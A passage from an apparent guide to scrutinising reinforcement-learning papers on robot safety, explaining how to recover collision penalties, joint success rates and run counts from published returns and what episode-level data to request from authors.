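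4. Look for separate reward terms in published logs. If deliveries contributed 9 points on average and distance 19, collisions must have subtracted 3, which means 1.5 per episode. A bonus that the paper describes precisely enough can also come out of the total. For one version of VLM-Safe-RL, the logged return in training was 31.8, while separate tests without the bonus gave 0.06.

5. Look for the returns of individual episodes. If failed runs always stop at ten metres, a return of 30 means a clean delivery, 28 a delivery with one collision, and 10 a clean failure. Counting the 30s gives the joint success, which no average could have revealed. This depends on the formula, and it would not work for the door robot, whose return of 9 had two meanings.

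6. Count the training runs. The reader should check whether the error bars cover separately trained agents or only episodes of one agent, and whether the paper shows every run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* found that papers not uncommonly selected the best few of several runs.

7. If the paper comes with saved policies, run them on new scenarios with a success test and a collision counter. This measures those agents, and says little about what the method would produce next time.

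If the penalty is the same for every collision, the return contains no information about how severe the collisions were. Without results for individual episodes, a reader usually can't recover the violation rate or joint success.

The table of test episodes, with success, each cost and the reason for ending in every row, is the most useful thing to request from a paper's authors. Agarwal and colleagues published all the individual runs behind their own experiments and urge others to do the same. A short email can cover the remaining questions: how many agents the authors trained and how many they left out, how they chose the checkpoint, how many configurations they tried for each method, and which version of the reward code they used. If they no longer have the episodes, they may still have the saved policies, which anyone can run again in a simulator. For a real robot, collisions that nobody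 recorded at the time usually cannot be recovered.
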